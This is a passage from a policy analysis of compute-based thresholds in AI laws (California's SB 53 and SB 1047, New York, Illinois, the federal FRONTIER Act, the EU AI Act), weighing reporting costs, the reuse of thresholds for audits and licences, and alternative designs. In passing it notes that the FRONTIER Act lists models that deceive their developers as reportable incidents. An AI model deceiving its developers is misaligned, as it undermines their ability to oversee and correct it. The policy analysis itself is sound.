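The waiting period makes merger notification more burdensome than a duty only to report, which may help explain why Congress acted. Companies lost time on every unnecessary notice, and officials had to review each one within 30 days. Officials don't have to read cash reports by a certain date, so unneeded reports can build up without causing an obvious problem. Most AI reports under the state laws are similar, because the developer has a deadline to file but its model stays in use whether or not anyone at the agency has read the report.

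### Hundreds of reports instead of millions

A defender of the fixed threshold can fairly reply that AI agencies will never face anything like 20.9 million reports, since even the largest case in the capacity table has 324. But the number of reports understates the work. A cash report is a standard form that the Treasury estimates takes about eight minutes to file, while an AI risk summary may take an expert two weeks to assess.

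At $300,000 a position, the 18 reviewers needed for all 81 models would cost $5.4 million a year. A state could afford that, and New York can charge its office's costs to large developers. It is less certain that a legislature that creates a reporting duty will also pay for the reviewers. California's proposal of two positions is discouraging, although its law also produces far fewer reports. Qualified reviewers may also be hard to find, because the developers filing the reports are competing to hire them.

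Software could reduce the number of readers an agency needs. Programs can check that a report has every required section, and current language models can compare it with the previous quarter's and list the changes. New York's regulator adopted a policy at the end of 2025 that allows its staff to test AI for their own work, according to Asrow. These checks could bring the time needed to review an unchanged model closer to 20 hours than 80.

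However, sorting works best when reports have the same structure. Cash reports are easy to search because they have fields for names, addresses and taxpayer numbers. Under SB 53, each large developer describes its own tests in its own terms, so two companies' results may not be comparable even after software has put them in one table. A program also can't easily find a risk that the developer left out. The agency would also have to keep confidential reports away from outside systems, including systems belonging to the companies that wrote the reports.

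Another reply is that a report can be useful even if nobody reads it when it arrives. After an incident, investigators could look up what the developer knew about its model and when, and what it told the state. A developer that expects this may write its reports more carefully. The cash reports support this argument, since investigators search them years later for names that meant nothing to anyone when the reports were filed.

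But an archive doesn't require developers to send quarterly reports on every old model. They could keep the records themselves and hand them over when an agency asks, which would cost less and leave fewer secrets on government computers. The advantage of filing is that a company can't quietly rewrite a document the state already holds, but a short annual filing could give much the same protection.

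The archive argument is also weaker for AI than for money laundering. Investigators who find a launderer three years late can still recover money and prosecute. California and New York wrote their laws for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A report that helps explain such a disaster afterwards has some value, but much less than one an official reads in time to warn somebody.

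## How a reporting threshold is reused for heavier rules

A fixed reporting threshold burdens developers more if a later legislature uses it to require an audit or a licence. Lawmakers began proposing heavier duties at 10^26 operations within months of Biden's executive order.

### Safety mandates, export licences and Senate bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, about three months after the order. The bill's threshold mirrored the order's, as the law firm Foley & Lardner noted, but its duties were much heavier. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of that spring's version, a developer had to decide before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. It had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't rule them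 out, it needed safeguards, including a way to shut the model down, and it could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained.

That version also covered models below 10^26 that were likely to perform as well as those above it. Later amendments replaced this performance test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the performance test guarded against under-inclusion and the cost floor against over-inclusion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) relied on the cost floor when it argued that the bill's requirements were "not onerous". Those requirements included a written safety protocol, a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and, from 2028, a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. The penalty for a first violation could be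 up to 10% of what the developer had spent on the model, excluding labour, which is up to $10 million for a $100 million model.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because of the threshold. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties.

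The federal government next used the same threshold for export controls. In January 2025, four months after proposing the reporting rule at 10^26 operations, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Framework. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. The framework exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and closed models trained with less compute than the largest open one. Its threshold would therefore have risen as open models were trained with more compute. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

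Two Senate proposals went further. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three colleagues published a framework under which developers would need a licence to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if it was general-purpose or meant for work in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or nuclear technology. Romney and others introduced a bill based on the framework that December, but the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which has no revenue or cost floor and would bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

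### Audits in Illinois and Congress

Illinois is the first state to tie an audit requirement to the threshold. Its SB 315, now law, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. As in California and New York, a developer counts as large if its revenue exceeds $500 million.

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have required audits more often. Companies above the same revenue floor would have had to hire an auditor within a year of enactment and again every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says the auditor would need a federal licence and would check whether the company followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Checking whether the framework is good enough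 is much closer to a safety mandate than SB 53, which lets each developer decide what its framework contains.

The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. The frontier-model rules went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on July 23, which has three tiers:

- Every developer above 10^26 would publish a short report on each new model and report safety incidents within 72 hours.
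- A developer that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would write a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed organization to assess its risk controls at least every six months.

The bill's most drastic power has no revenue or spending condition. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model's training, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This should rarely affect the developer of an outdated, harmless model, because the Secretary would have to justify the finding. The bigger problem is under-inclusion. The Secretary could not use this power against an equally dangerous model that fell below the threshold, such as one trained with 3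 × 10^25 operations. The government would then lack the authority to act, whereas under a law that only requires reports it would lack information about the model.

None of the federal bills had become law by late 2026. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

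| Measure | 10^26 kept? | Heavier duty | Second filter | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Yes, but an agency could change it from 2027 | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, outside audits | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
| Romney framework (Senate, 2024) | Yes, as an initial figure | Licence before release | General-purpose models or four risky fields | Bill based on it expired |
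| AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | Yes, as a minimum | Export licence for weights | Closed models above the largest open one | Withdrawn before compliance date |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senate, 2025) | Yes | Federal testing before deployment | None | Not enacted |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Yes | Annual audit from 2028 | Revenue above $500 million | Law |
| Great American AI Act (House draft, 2026) | Yes | Audit every six months | Revenue above $500 million | Split into separate bills |
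| FRONTIER Act (House, 2026) | Yes, but an agency could raise it | Annual audits, six-monthly assessments, emergency orders | Revenue and AI spending, except for emergency orders | In committee |

### Why drafters keep the number

In the seven weeks between the June draft and the July bill, the sponsors replaced the revenue conditions, cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, added models that deceive their developers to the list of incidents, and required large developers to file ownership details. They also gave the Commerce Department power to raise the compute threshold later, but left its starting value at 10^26.

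A legislator can defend a familiar threshold more easily than a new one. Someone who proposes 10^26 can point to laws in three states, while someone who proposes 3 × 10^26 has to explain why it shouldn't be 2 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^26. Maldonado argues that the existing definitions have "no strong technical basis", but the sponsor of a replacement might have to admit at a hearing that its basis isn't much better.

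Lawmakers also copy definitions so that companies don't have to follow several. Apart from the revenue conditions, the July changes brought the bill closer to the laws in New York and Illinois. Its wording on which training counts towards 10^26 is almost identical to SB 53's. Both use the phrase "a preceding foundation model", which is not in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

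Copying another state's definition can remove safeguards against covering too many models. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million floor on computing costs, but the March 2026 amendments dropped it in favour of California's language, as Maldonado recounts. That change matters little for a seven-item transparency report, but it would matter much more if New York later used the simplified definition to decide which models need a licence.

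Heavier duties are also easier to introduce when an agency already knows which companies they would cover. New York and Illinois could use large developers' ownership filings to notify them of a new duty almost immediately. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal register. California has no such register, but its emergency services office will know most of the large developers from their quarterly risk summaries.

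### Greenhouse-gas reports and the methane charge

American climate policy includes a heavier rule built on a reporting threshold. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency required facilities in many industries to measure and report their greenhouse-gas emissions if they emitted the equivalent of at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It did not require them to reduce those emissions.

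In 2022 Congress used this threshold for a charge on methane, the main component of natural gas. The charge applied to oil and gas facilities that reported more than 25,000 tonnes under the 2009 programme. It was $900 per tonne of methane for 2024 and was due to rise to $1,500 for 2026. Congress also limited the charge to methane above an allowance based on how much oil or gas a facility handled. A facility that exceeded its allowance by 1,000 tonnes in 2024 would have owed $900,000.

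The existing reports gave Congress a list of facilities and a way to calculate what each one owed. The charge also made reporting harder. Congress told the agency to base the figures on measured data, and in 2024 the agency tightened its reporting rules for oil and gas. Reusing a reporting threshold can therefore make the original reports more burdensome as well as add a new duty.

In March 2025 President Trump signed a resolution that cancelled the agency's rule for collecting the charge. In July, before the first payments were due, Congress postponed the charge itself until 2034. That September the agency proposed to end greenhouse-gas reporting for most industries and suspend it for oil and gas until 2034, to match the new date for the charge. The dispute over the charge therefore affected reporting too, but it can't be the only reason for the proposal, since most of the industries that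 would stop reporting never faced the charge.

A developer worried about reuse can fairly cite this history, but there are two reasons not to rely on it heavily. First, the 25,000-tonne threshold still identified large polluters in 2022, because a tonne of carbon dioxide did about as much harm then as in 2009, whereas an AI model trained with 10^26 operations falls further behind the frontier every year. Second, it is a single example, chosen because reuse occurred. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has lasted more than fifty years without becoming a limit on how much cash people can use.

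### Adding reuse to the inequality

The earlier condition for tolerating a fixed threshold was S(c + a) < U, where S is the number of excess models, c + a the cost of each report and U the cost of keeping the threshold current. Let p be the chance, in a given year, that a heavier duty applies at the same number because the reporting law left it there. Let H be the cost of that duty per excess model. The condition becomes

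S(c + a + pH) < U

Suppose again that a report costs $50,000 in total, and that H is $1.64 million, the figure assumed earlier for a 60-day licence on a $100 million model. A 3% chance of reuse then adds an expected cost of $49,200 per model, about the same as the report. If keeping the threshold current costs $5 million a year, updating it becomes worthwhile at about 50 excess models instead of 100. The chance of reuse would therefore be enough to justify updating the threshold under the forecast of 68 excess models in 2028, but not under the forecast of 19.

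The result depends strongly on what the heavier duty is and how much the model cost. Training a model at 10^26 operations now costs about $28 million, which reduces the cost of a 60-day wait to about $460,000. An audit may cost even less per model, because one audit can cover all of a company's models. The audit figure below assumes a cost of $500,000 a year, split across five covered models.

| Heavier duty | H per model | Chance of reuse that costs as much as a $50,000 report |
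|---|---|---|
| 60-day licence, $100 million model | $1.64 million | 3% |
| 60-day licence, $28 million model | $460,000 | 11% |
| Annual audit, shared by five models | $100,000 | 50% |

Even the audit figure may be too high for most excess models. If a large developer already needs an audit for its newest model, covering an old one might take the auditor only a few extra days. The licence figures may be too low because they leave out lost sales.

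Reuse also becomes more likely the longer a threshold stays in place. Suppose a licensing law has a 3% chance of passing each year and is never repealed. By the fifth year, there is about a 14% chance that it is in force, and the expected cost at the higher price is about $232,000 per model, more than four times the cost of the report. Legislatures also withdraw heavy rules, however, as they did with the methane charge.

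There is little evidence for estimating p directly. No American legislature has passed a licensing requirement at 10^26 in the three years since Biden's order. Three years without one would happen 91% of the time if the chance were 3% a year and 51% of the time if it were 20%, so the record is compatible with either figure. Audits are clearly more likely than licensing, since Illinois has already adopted them and two federal proposals included them. The heavier duty that lawmakers have enacted is therefore the one that adds least to the cost of excess coverage.

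A second filter reduces this cost further. If a revenue floor exempts half of the excess models from the heavier duty, the expected cost of a 3% chance of reuse falls from $49,200 to $24,600 per model, and the break-even point rises from about 50 excess models to 67. SB 1047's cost floor would have reduced the expected cost more, because at current prices it would probably exempt most of the outdated models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no such filter, so the full cost of the tests would apply to every covered model.

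### Is the reporting law responsible?

A defender of fixed thresholds can reply that a reporting law should not be blamed for what a later legislature does. A bill that requires audits or licences needs its own hearings and votes, and legislators can count the models it would cover unnecessarily then. If they pass it anyway, they have either judged the over-inclusion acceptable or made a mistake of their own.

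SB 1047 supports this reply. Biden's order had already made the number familiar, but Newsom still questioned the threshold when heavy duties were attached to it. He then accepted the same number for SB 53. We would expect this pattern if a light duty makes a crude threshold tolerable. The table also shows that drafters usually notice the problem, since every measure except the Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses a second filter to limit at least some of its heavier duties.

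Heavier duties can also arise without an earlier reporting law. Before California passed SB 53, a July 2025 version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly. Illinois adopted reporting and audits in the same law. Virginia considered licensing independent auditors in earlier versions of SB 384 but passed the bill only as a study of the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

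The federal government has restricted specific models without using a compute threshold. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the White House used existing export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users to avoid breaking the order. The White House could have issued that order even if no statute contained the 10^26 threshold.

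This reply reduces p considerably, because p should include only the reuse that an updated threshold would have prevented. Suppose the chance of a licence requirement at 10^26 is 3%, and would be 2% if the reporting law had a current number. Only the 1-point difference counts against the fixed threshold, which comes to $16,400 per model, about a third of the cost of the report. A single state's decision may matter even less. If California raised its threshold, a drafter in another state could still copy 10^26 from New York or Illinois.

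But the reply doesn't bring p down to zero. Although later legislators vote separately, one who wants a different number has to defend it and accept that companies will face two definitions. New York gave up its $100 million floor to match California, even though nobody had shown that California's definition was a better measure of risk. An outdated threshold in a reporting law therefore makes an outdated threshold in a heavier law somewhat more likely. The size of that effect is unknown, and it would have to be large to outweigh the cost of the reports.

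### Telling borrowing from coincidence

Several drafters could have arrived at 10^26 independently. It is a round number, and in early 2024 it was just above the compute used to train any known model, so anyone who wanted to regulate only future models might have picked it. The European Union chose 10^25, which shows that the choice wasn't inevitable.

The date of a bill helps distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a drafter who copied an earlier law would always use 10^26, and one starting fresh in 2024 would have used it half the time. Finding 10^26 in a 2024 bill doubles the odds that its drafter copied it. By 2026 models had exceeded 10^26, and a drafter starting fresh might have preferred 10^27 or a test of capabilities. If only one in five would still have chosen 10^26, finding it in a 2026 bill raises the odds of copying fivefold. These proportions are guesses, but the number is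 clearly better evidence of copying in the FRONTIER Act (2026) than in SB 1047 (2024).

The drafters of the FRONTIER Act almost certainly borrowed its definition from the state laws, because it describes fine-tuning in nearly the same sentence. Two drafters might independently choose 10^26, but they are unlikely to arrive at such similar wording by chance. The sponsors also seem to have taken the idea of audits from Illinois. IAPP's *A view from DC* says the federal framework builds on the Illinois audit requirement, and that it is probably no coincidence that the draft appeared so soon after the Illinois legislature passed its bill.

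But copying a definition doesn't show that the reporting laws made the heavier duty more likely to pass. Researchers would need drafting records or interviews in which sponsors explained why they kept the number and whether they had considered another. They could also check whether states with reporting laws later adopted audits or licences more often than similar states without reporting laws. If so, the reporting laws would be a more plausible cause, although states that worry more about AI might adopt both.

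A change to one of the existing thresholds would better test whether drafters follow existing laws. If California's Legislature raised its number after the state's first annual review of the definitions, and later audit bills in other states used the new figure, that would be good evidence that they do. If those bills kept 10^26, their drafters might still be copying New York or Illinois, so researchers would need to check the bills' wording too.

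## Ways to keep a fixed threshold and reduce its excess coverage

A legislature can keep the 10^26 threshold but require less of some developers above it, or let the reporting duty expire. It can also try to prevent later laws from using the same threshold.

### Lighter duties at lower thresholds

The European Union has one compute threshold for light duties and another for heavier ones. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Its developer must document the model and publish some information about it. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

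The lower threshold covers far more models. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 in mid-2025, and another 126 that might be. Epoch AI's list at 10^25 had 33. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains that 10^23 is roughly what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. At current prices, such a run costs about $28,000. If the paperwork took 100 hours at $150 an hour, it would cost $15,000, more than half as much as the training.

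Although the duties are light, the Commission tried to limit excess coverage. Its final guidelines raised the threshold from the draft's 10^22 to 10^23 and clarified which kinds of output count, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The threshold is only indicative. Freshfields notes that a model limited to a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, falls outside the rules even above 10^23, while a model below it may fall inside if it can do many different things.

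Neither threshold seems to have changed in 2026. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* mentions guidelines on general-purpose AI dated July 18, 2026, but the year is probably a misprint for 2025.

Within the EU, lighter duties come with a lower threshold, as Heim and Koessler recommend. But the EU's heavier duties start at a tenth of the compute that triggers California's lighter ones, so the weight of a duty doesn't by itself determine where lawmakers set the threshold.

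An American legislature could keep the 10^26 threshold for a basic report and require safety frameworks or audits only above 10^27. That would save developers and agencies the most expensive paperwork on models between the two thresholds. It would also give the drafter of a later licensing bill a higher number to copy. But both thresholds would go out of date.

### Conditions on the company

A revenue floor exempts small companies. California lawmakers first set theirs at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups and later raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025). But revenue is a poor measure of how much AI work a company does.

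Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest a threshold based on research spending instead of compute. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They think five to ten American firms are developing AI at the frontier.

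The two conditions drop different developers. Suppose each of these has trained a model above 10^26, and the law exempts anyone who fails the second condition:

| Developer | Revenue above $500 million | AI research above $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with $40 million in revenue and one $28 million training run | Dropped | Dropped |
| Start-up with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI research | Dropped | Covered |
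| Large retailer with one $28 million training run | Covered | Dropped |

The research condition gives better results in the last two rows. A start-up that spends $2 billion a year may well be at the frontier before it sells anything, while the retailer almost certainly isn't.

Neither condition exempts a leading company's twentieth model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan would also change what the company reports on. The company would regularly tell the agency about major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one, and the agency would receive one report per company each period. Ten companies reporting quarterly would send 40 reports a year. At 80 hours each, reading them would take 3,200 hours, or a little more than two reviewers' time for the year.

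A company could try to stay below $1 billion by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. Deciding which spending counts could be harder. Their sample definition refers to models with reasoning comparable to or better than "typical human cognition", and accountants could disagree about whether a given salary was spent on such models.

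They take under-inclusion more seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law aimed at the largest firms would miss those models. They admit they have no very good answer to this. In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, written for California's AI policy working group, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures over developer-based thresholds, because compute is clear and measurable.

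A law could also combine compute and spending thresholds, covering only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spend more than a set amount on AI. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier works in close to this way. This keeps the familiar compute threshold but excludes most of the companies that cross it only because computing has become cheap.

### A threshold that follows the largest run

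A statute can contain a formula that moves the threshold without a new vote. The earlier forecasts found that the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays fairly steady from year to year. If T is the threshold and L is the largest training run to date, a law could set

T = 10^26 or L/10, whichever is greater

The largest publicly known run took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A tenth of that is 5 × 10^25, which is below 10^26, so the threshold would stay at 10^26 for now. Once somebody completed a run of 10^28, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and would no longer cover Grok-3. If the frontier grew fivefold a year, the developer of a model that was the largest at its release would need to report on it for about 17 months.

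Setting the threshold by formula would reduce costs for developers and agencies, and a later law that copied the formula would not contain an outdated number. Because the threshold could only rise, a developer that planned a run in March would never unexpectedly find itself covered in November.

In practice, the largest run may be secret. If somebody has completed an undisclosed run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, as the growth trend implies, the threshold should be 2.5 × 10^26; otherwise it should be 10^26. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations therefore cannot know whether it must report.

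An agency could collect the figures confidentially and announce the threshold each year. California would have to add a question to SB 53's basic report, because training compute isn't among its seven items. Anyone could multiply the announced threshold by ten to get the size of the largest run. To hide the exact figure, the agency could round the threshold down to a fixed step, such as 10^26, 3 × 10^26 or 10^27. If it announced 3 × 10^26, outsiders would learn only that the largest run was between 3 × 10^27 and 10^28. The agency still might not know about a larger run in a country where it had no authority.

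European guidelines address a similar problem in their test for modified models, which uses a threshold of a third of the original training compute. The company modifying the model may not know the original figure, so the guidelines provide fixed substitutes. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^25, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025). An American formula could likewise fall back on 10^26 whenever the agency had not announced a higher threshold.

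A formula also makes disputes about measurement more important. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computing twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. The answer affects only that developer under a fixed threshold, but under a frontier-relative threshold, a counting method that added 20% to the leading company's total would also raise the threshold for everyone else by 20%.

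Lawmakers could avoid the secrecy problem by raising the threshold on a schedule, but the forecast behind the schedule could be wrong. Suppose the threshold starts at a tenth of the largest run and the statute raises it fivefold each year, while the largest run only doubles. After three years, the threshold has grown 125-fold and the largest run eightfold, so the threshold exceeds the largest run and nobody has to report. Doubling the threshold each year would be safer, although it would leave some excess coverage if the largest run grew faster.

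### Short forms and an end to reporting

A law can keep the threshold unchanged and require less information about ordinary models. For an older model, the developer could confirm once a year that the model is still in use, that its tools and safeguards haven't changed, and that no incidents have occurred.

This could save a great deal of work. In the earlier example, full quarterly reports on all 81 models covered by the end of 2028 took 25,920 hours to review. If only the 34 new models needed full reports, and each of the other 47 needed one short form a year that took two hours to check, the total would fall to 10,974 hours, which ten reviewers could manage. If the 19 excess models among the 34 also used the short form, the total would fall to about 4,930 hours.

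If a short form took the developer ten hours at $300 an hour, it would cost $3,000 to prepare and about $400 to review. At the earlier figure of $5 million a year for keeping the threshold current, updating would save money only above about 1,470 excess models a year. With full reports, it would save money above about 30. Under the higher forecast of 68 excess models a year, the fixed threshold is therefore tolerable with a short form but not with full reports.

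The law still has to define an ordinary model. A model's age is easy to check, but an age test doesn't help with new models that are far behind the frontier. One option is to compare each new model with the developer's own largest one, and let the developer file a short form if the new model used less than a tenth as much compute. The developer knows both figures, so secrecy isn't a problem. This would help OpenAI with its twentieth model, but a revenue floor wouldn't. It wouldn't help a start-up whose only model is also its largest, so the comparison and a revenue floor would work well together.

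A short form could hide an important change. An old model can become more dangerous when its developer connects it to new tools or trains it further. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the same model often performs better when it uses more computing power to answer a question. Any such change should require a new full report. A small model that imitates a larger one could also be more capable than one would expect from its own training compute.

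The law could instead end routine reports after a set period, such as two years, while keeping the duty to report incidents. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model if it has fallen out of use, or if months of deployment show that it hasn't materially contributed to the risk in question. They leave open whether the developer, an outside party or the regulator should decide. Letting the developer decide takes little work but relies on its honesty, while a regulator would need time to examine each request. As a compromise, the developer could give notice and stop reporting after 60 days unless the regulator objects.

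The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which places it in a heavier regulatory tier. Maldonado explains that a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This gives the EU law a second stage of assessment that a reporting-only law lacks, but if the only duty were a $3,000 form, preparing and judging the evidence would usually cost more than it saved.

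The EU gives providers of older general-purpose models more time to comply, but it does not exempt models because of age alone. According to EUbusiness, providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. A provider may therefore have to document a model for the first time when it is more than two years old.

### Sunsets and required reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It would force a vote on the threshold, something the $10,000 rule for cash reports has gone fifty years without. But if the legislature deadlocked, the state could lose all its reports, including those on the most advanced models. A safer version would keep the reporting duty in force and raise the threshold to 10^27 if lawmakers missed the date. However, companies that wanted a higher threshold would then have a reason to delay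 the vote.

A required review carries less risk but may also achieve less. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, on Public.Law, lists what the California Department of Technology must consider in its annual review of SB 53's definitions, including whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favor a plain compute threshold. Outsiders would find it hard to check a company's research budget, or its largest training run if that run is secret.

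The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, and its first report is due by January 1, 2027. As of August 2026, the state's register of agency reports listed nothing filed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). *Trust but Verify*, written by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, says that which companies the law should cover is still among the main choices in carrying it out.

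Arnold and Bernardo warned in April 2025 that California's AI laws would probably lack a way to update their definitions unless someone pushed for one. They were largely right, since SB 53 provides only for recommendations on updating them.

Giving an agency the power to update the threshold may not be enough either. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The threshold was still unchanged in July.

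A law can also make certain events trigger a review. The European Commission did this in July 2026 for the thresholds above which firms must put derivatives trades through a clearing house, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending RTS on clearing thresholds under EMIR* (2026). An AI law could require a review once 50 models were covered or somebody reported a run above 10^27. Reviews would happen when excess coverage was growing, but they would not reduce it until somebody changed the threshold.

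### A definition for reporting only

SB 53's definitions apply only "for the purposes of this chapter". A stronger clause could bar agencies from requiring a licence, an audit or prior approval because a model meets the definition. In New York, for example, it would prevent the state's AI office from treating its power to add reporting duties as a power to require audits.

The clause could not bind a later legislature, because when two ordinary statutes conflict, the later one normally prevails. A 2029 bill could repeal the clause, or require audits above 10^26 under a new definition without mentioning the old one. If legislatures could bind their successors, any temporary majority could make its policies permanent. A clause in California's law would also not bind Illinois or Congress.

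It might still make reuse a little less likely, because a sponsor would have to explain why the state was abandoning its promise. But SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with audits tied to 10^26, California would have a reason to keep its reporting threshold at the same number.

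California is already considering heavier duties. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a November 2026 state report that recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's training and deployment, and the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. If the Legislature attached these duties to SB 53's definition, outdated models would need independent tests a few years after the state had required little more than disclosure. However, the announcement calls for standards that all AI companies must follow, so a new law might not use the compute threshold.

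The risk that a heavier law will reuse the threshold matters more once reports are cheap. A 3% chance of a 60-day licence for a model that cost $28 million adds an expected cost of about $13,800, four times the $3,400 cost of a short form. Shortening the form doesn't reduce that expected cost. A second condition or a moving threshold can, provided the drafters of the heavier law copy those parts as well as the number.

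| Design | Cost to developers | Cost to agencies | Cost of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold for heavier duties | Lower for frameworks and audits | Lower, with fewer long reports | Lower if later laws copy the higher number |
| Revenue floor | Lower for small companies | Slightly lower | Lower if later laws keep the floor |
| Research-spending condition | Lower for all but the largest AI developers | Much lower with one report per company | Lower if later laws keep the condition |
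| Threshold tied to the largest run | Much lower as the frontier moves | Much lower, apart from the work of setting it | Lower if later laws copy the formula |
| Short form for ordinary models | Much lower | Much lower | Unchanged |
| End to routine reports after two years | Lower for old models | Lower for old models | Unchanged |
| Sunset or required review | Unchanged until the threshold moves | Slightly higher during reviews | Lower only if the threshold moves |
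| Reporting-only clause | Unchanged | Unchanged | Slightly lower |
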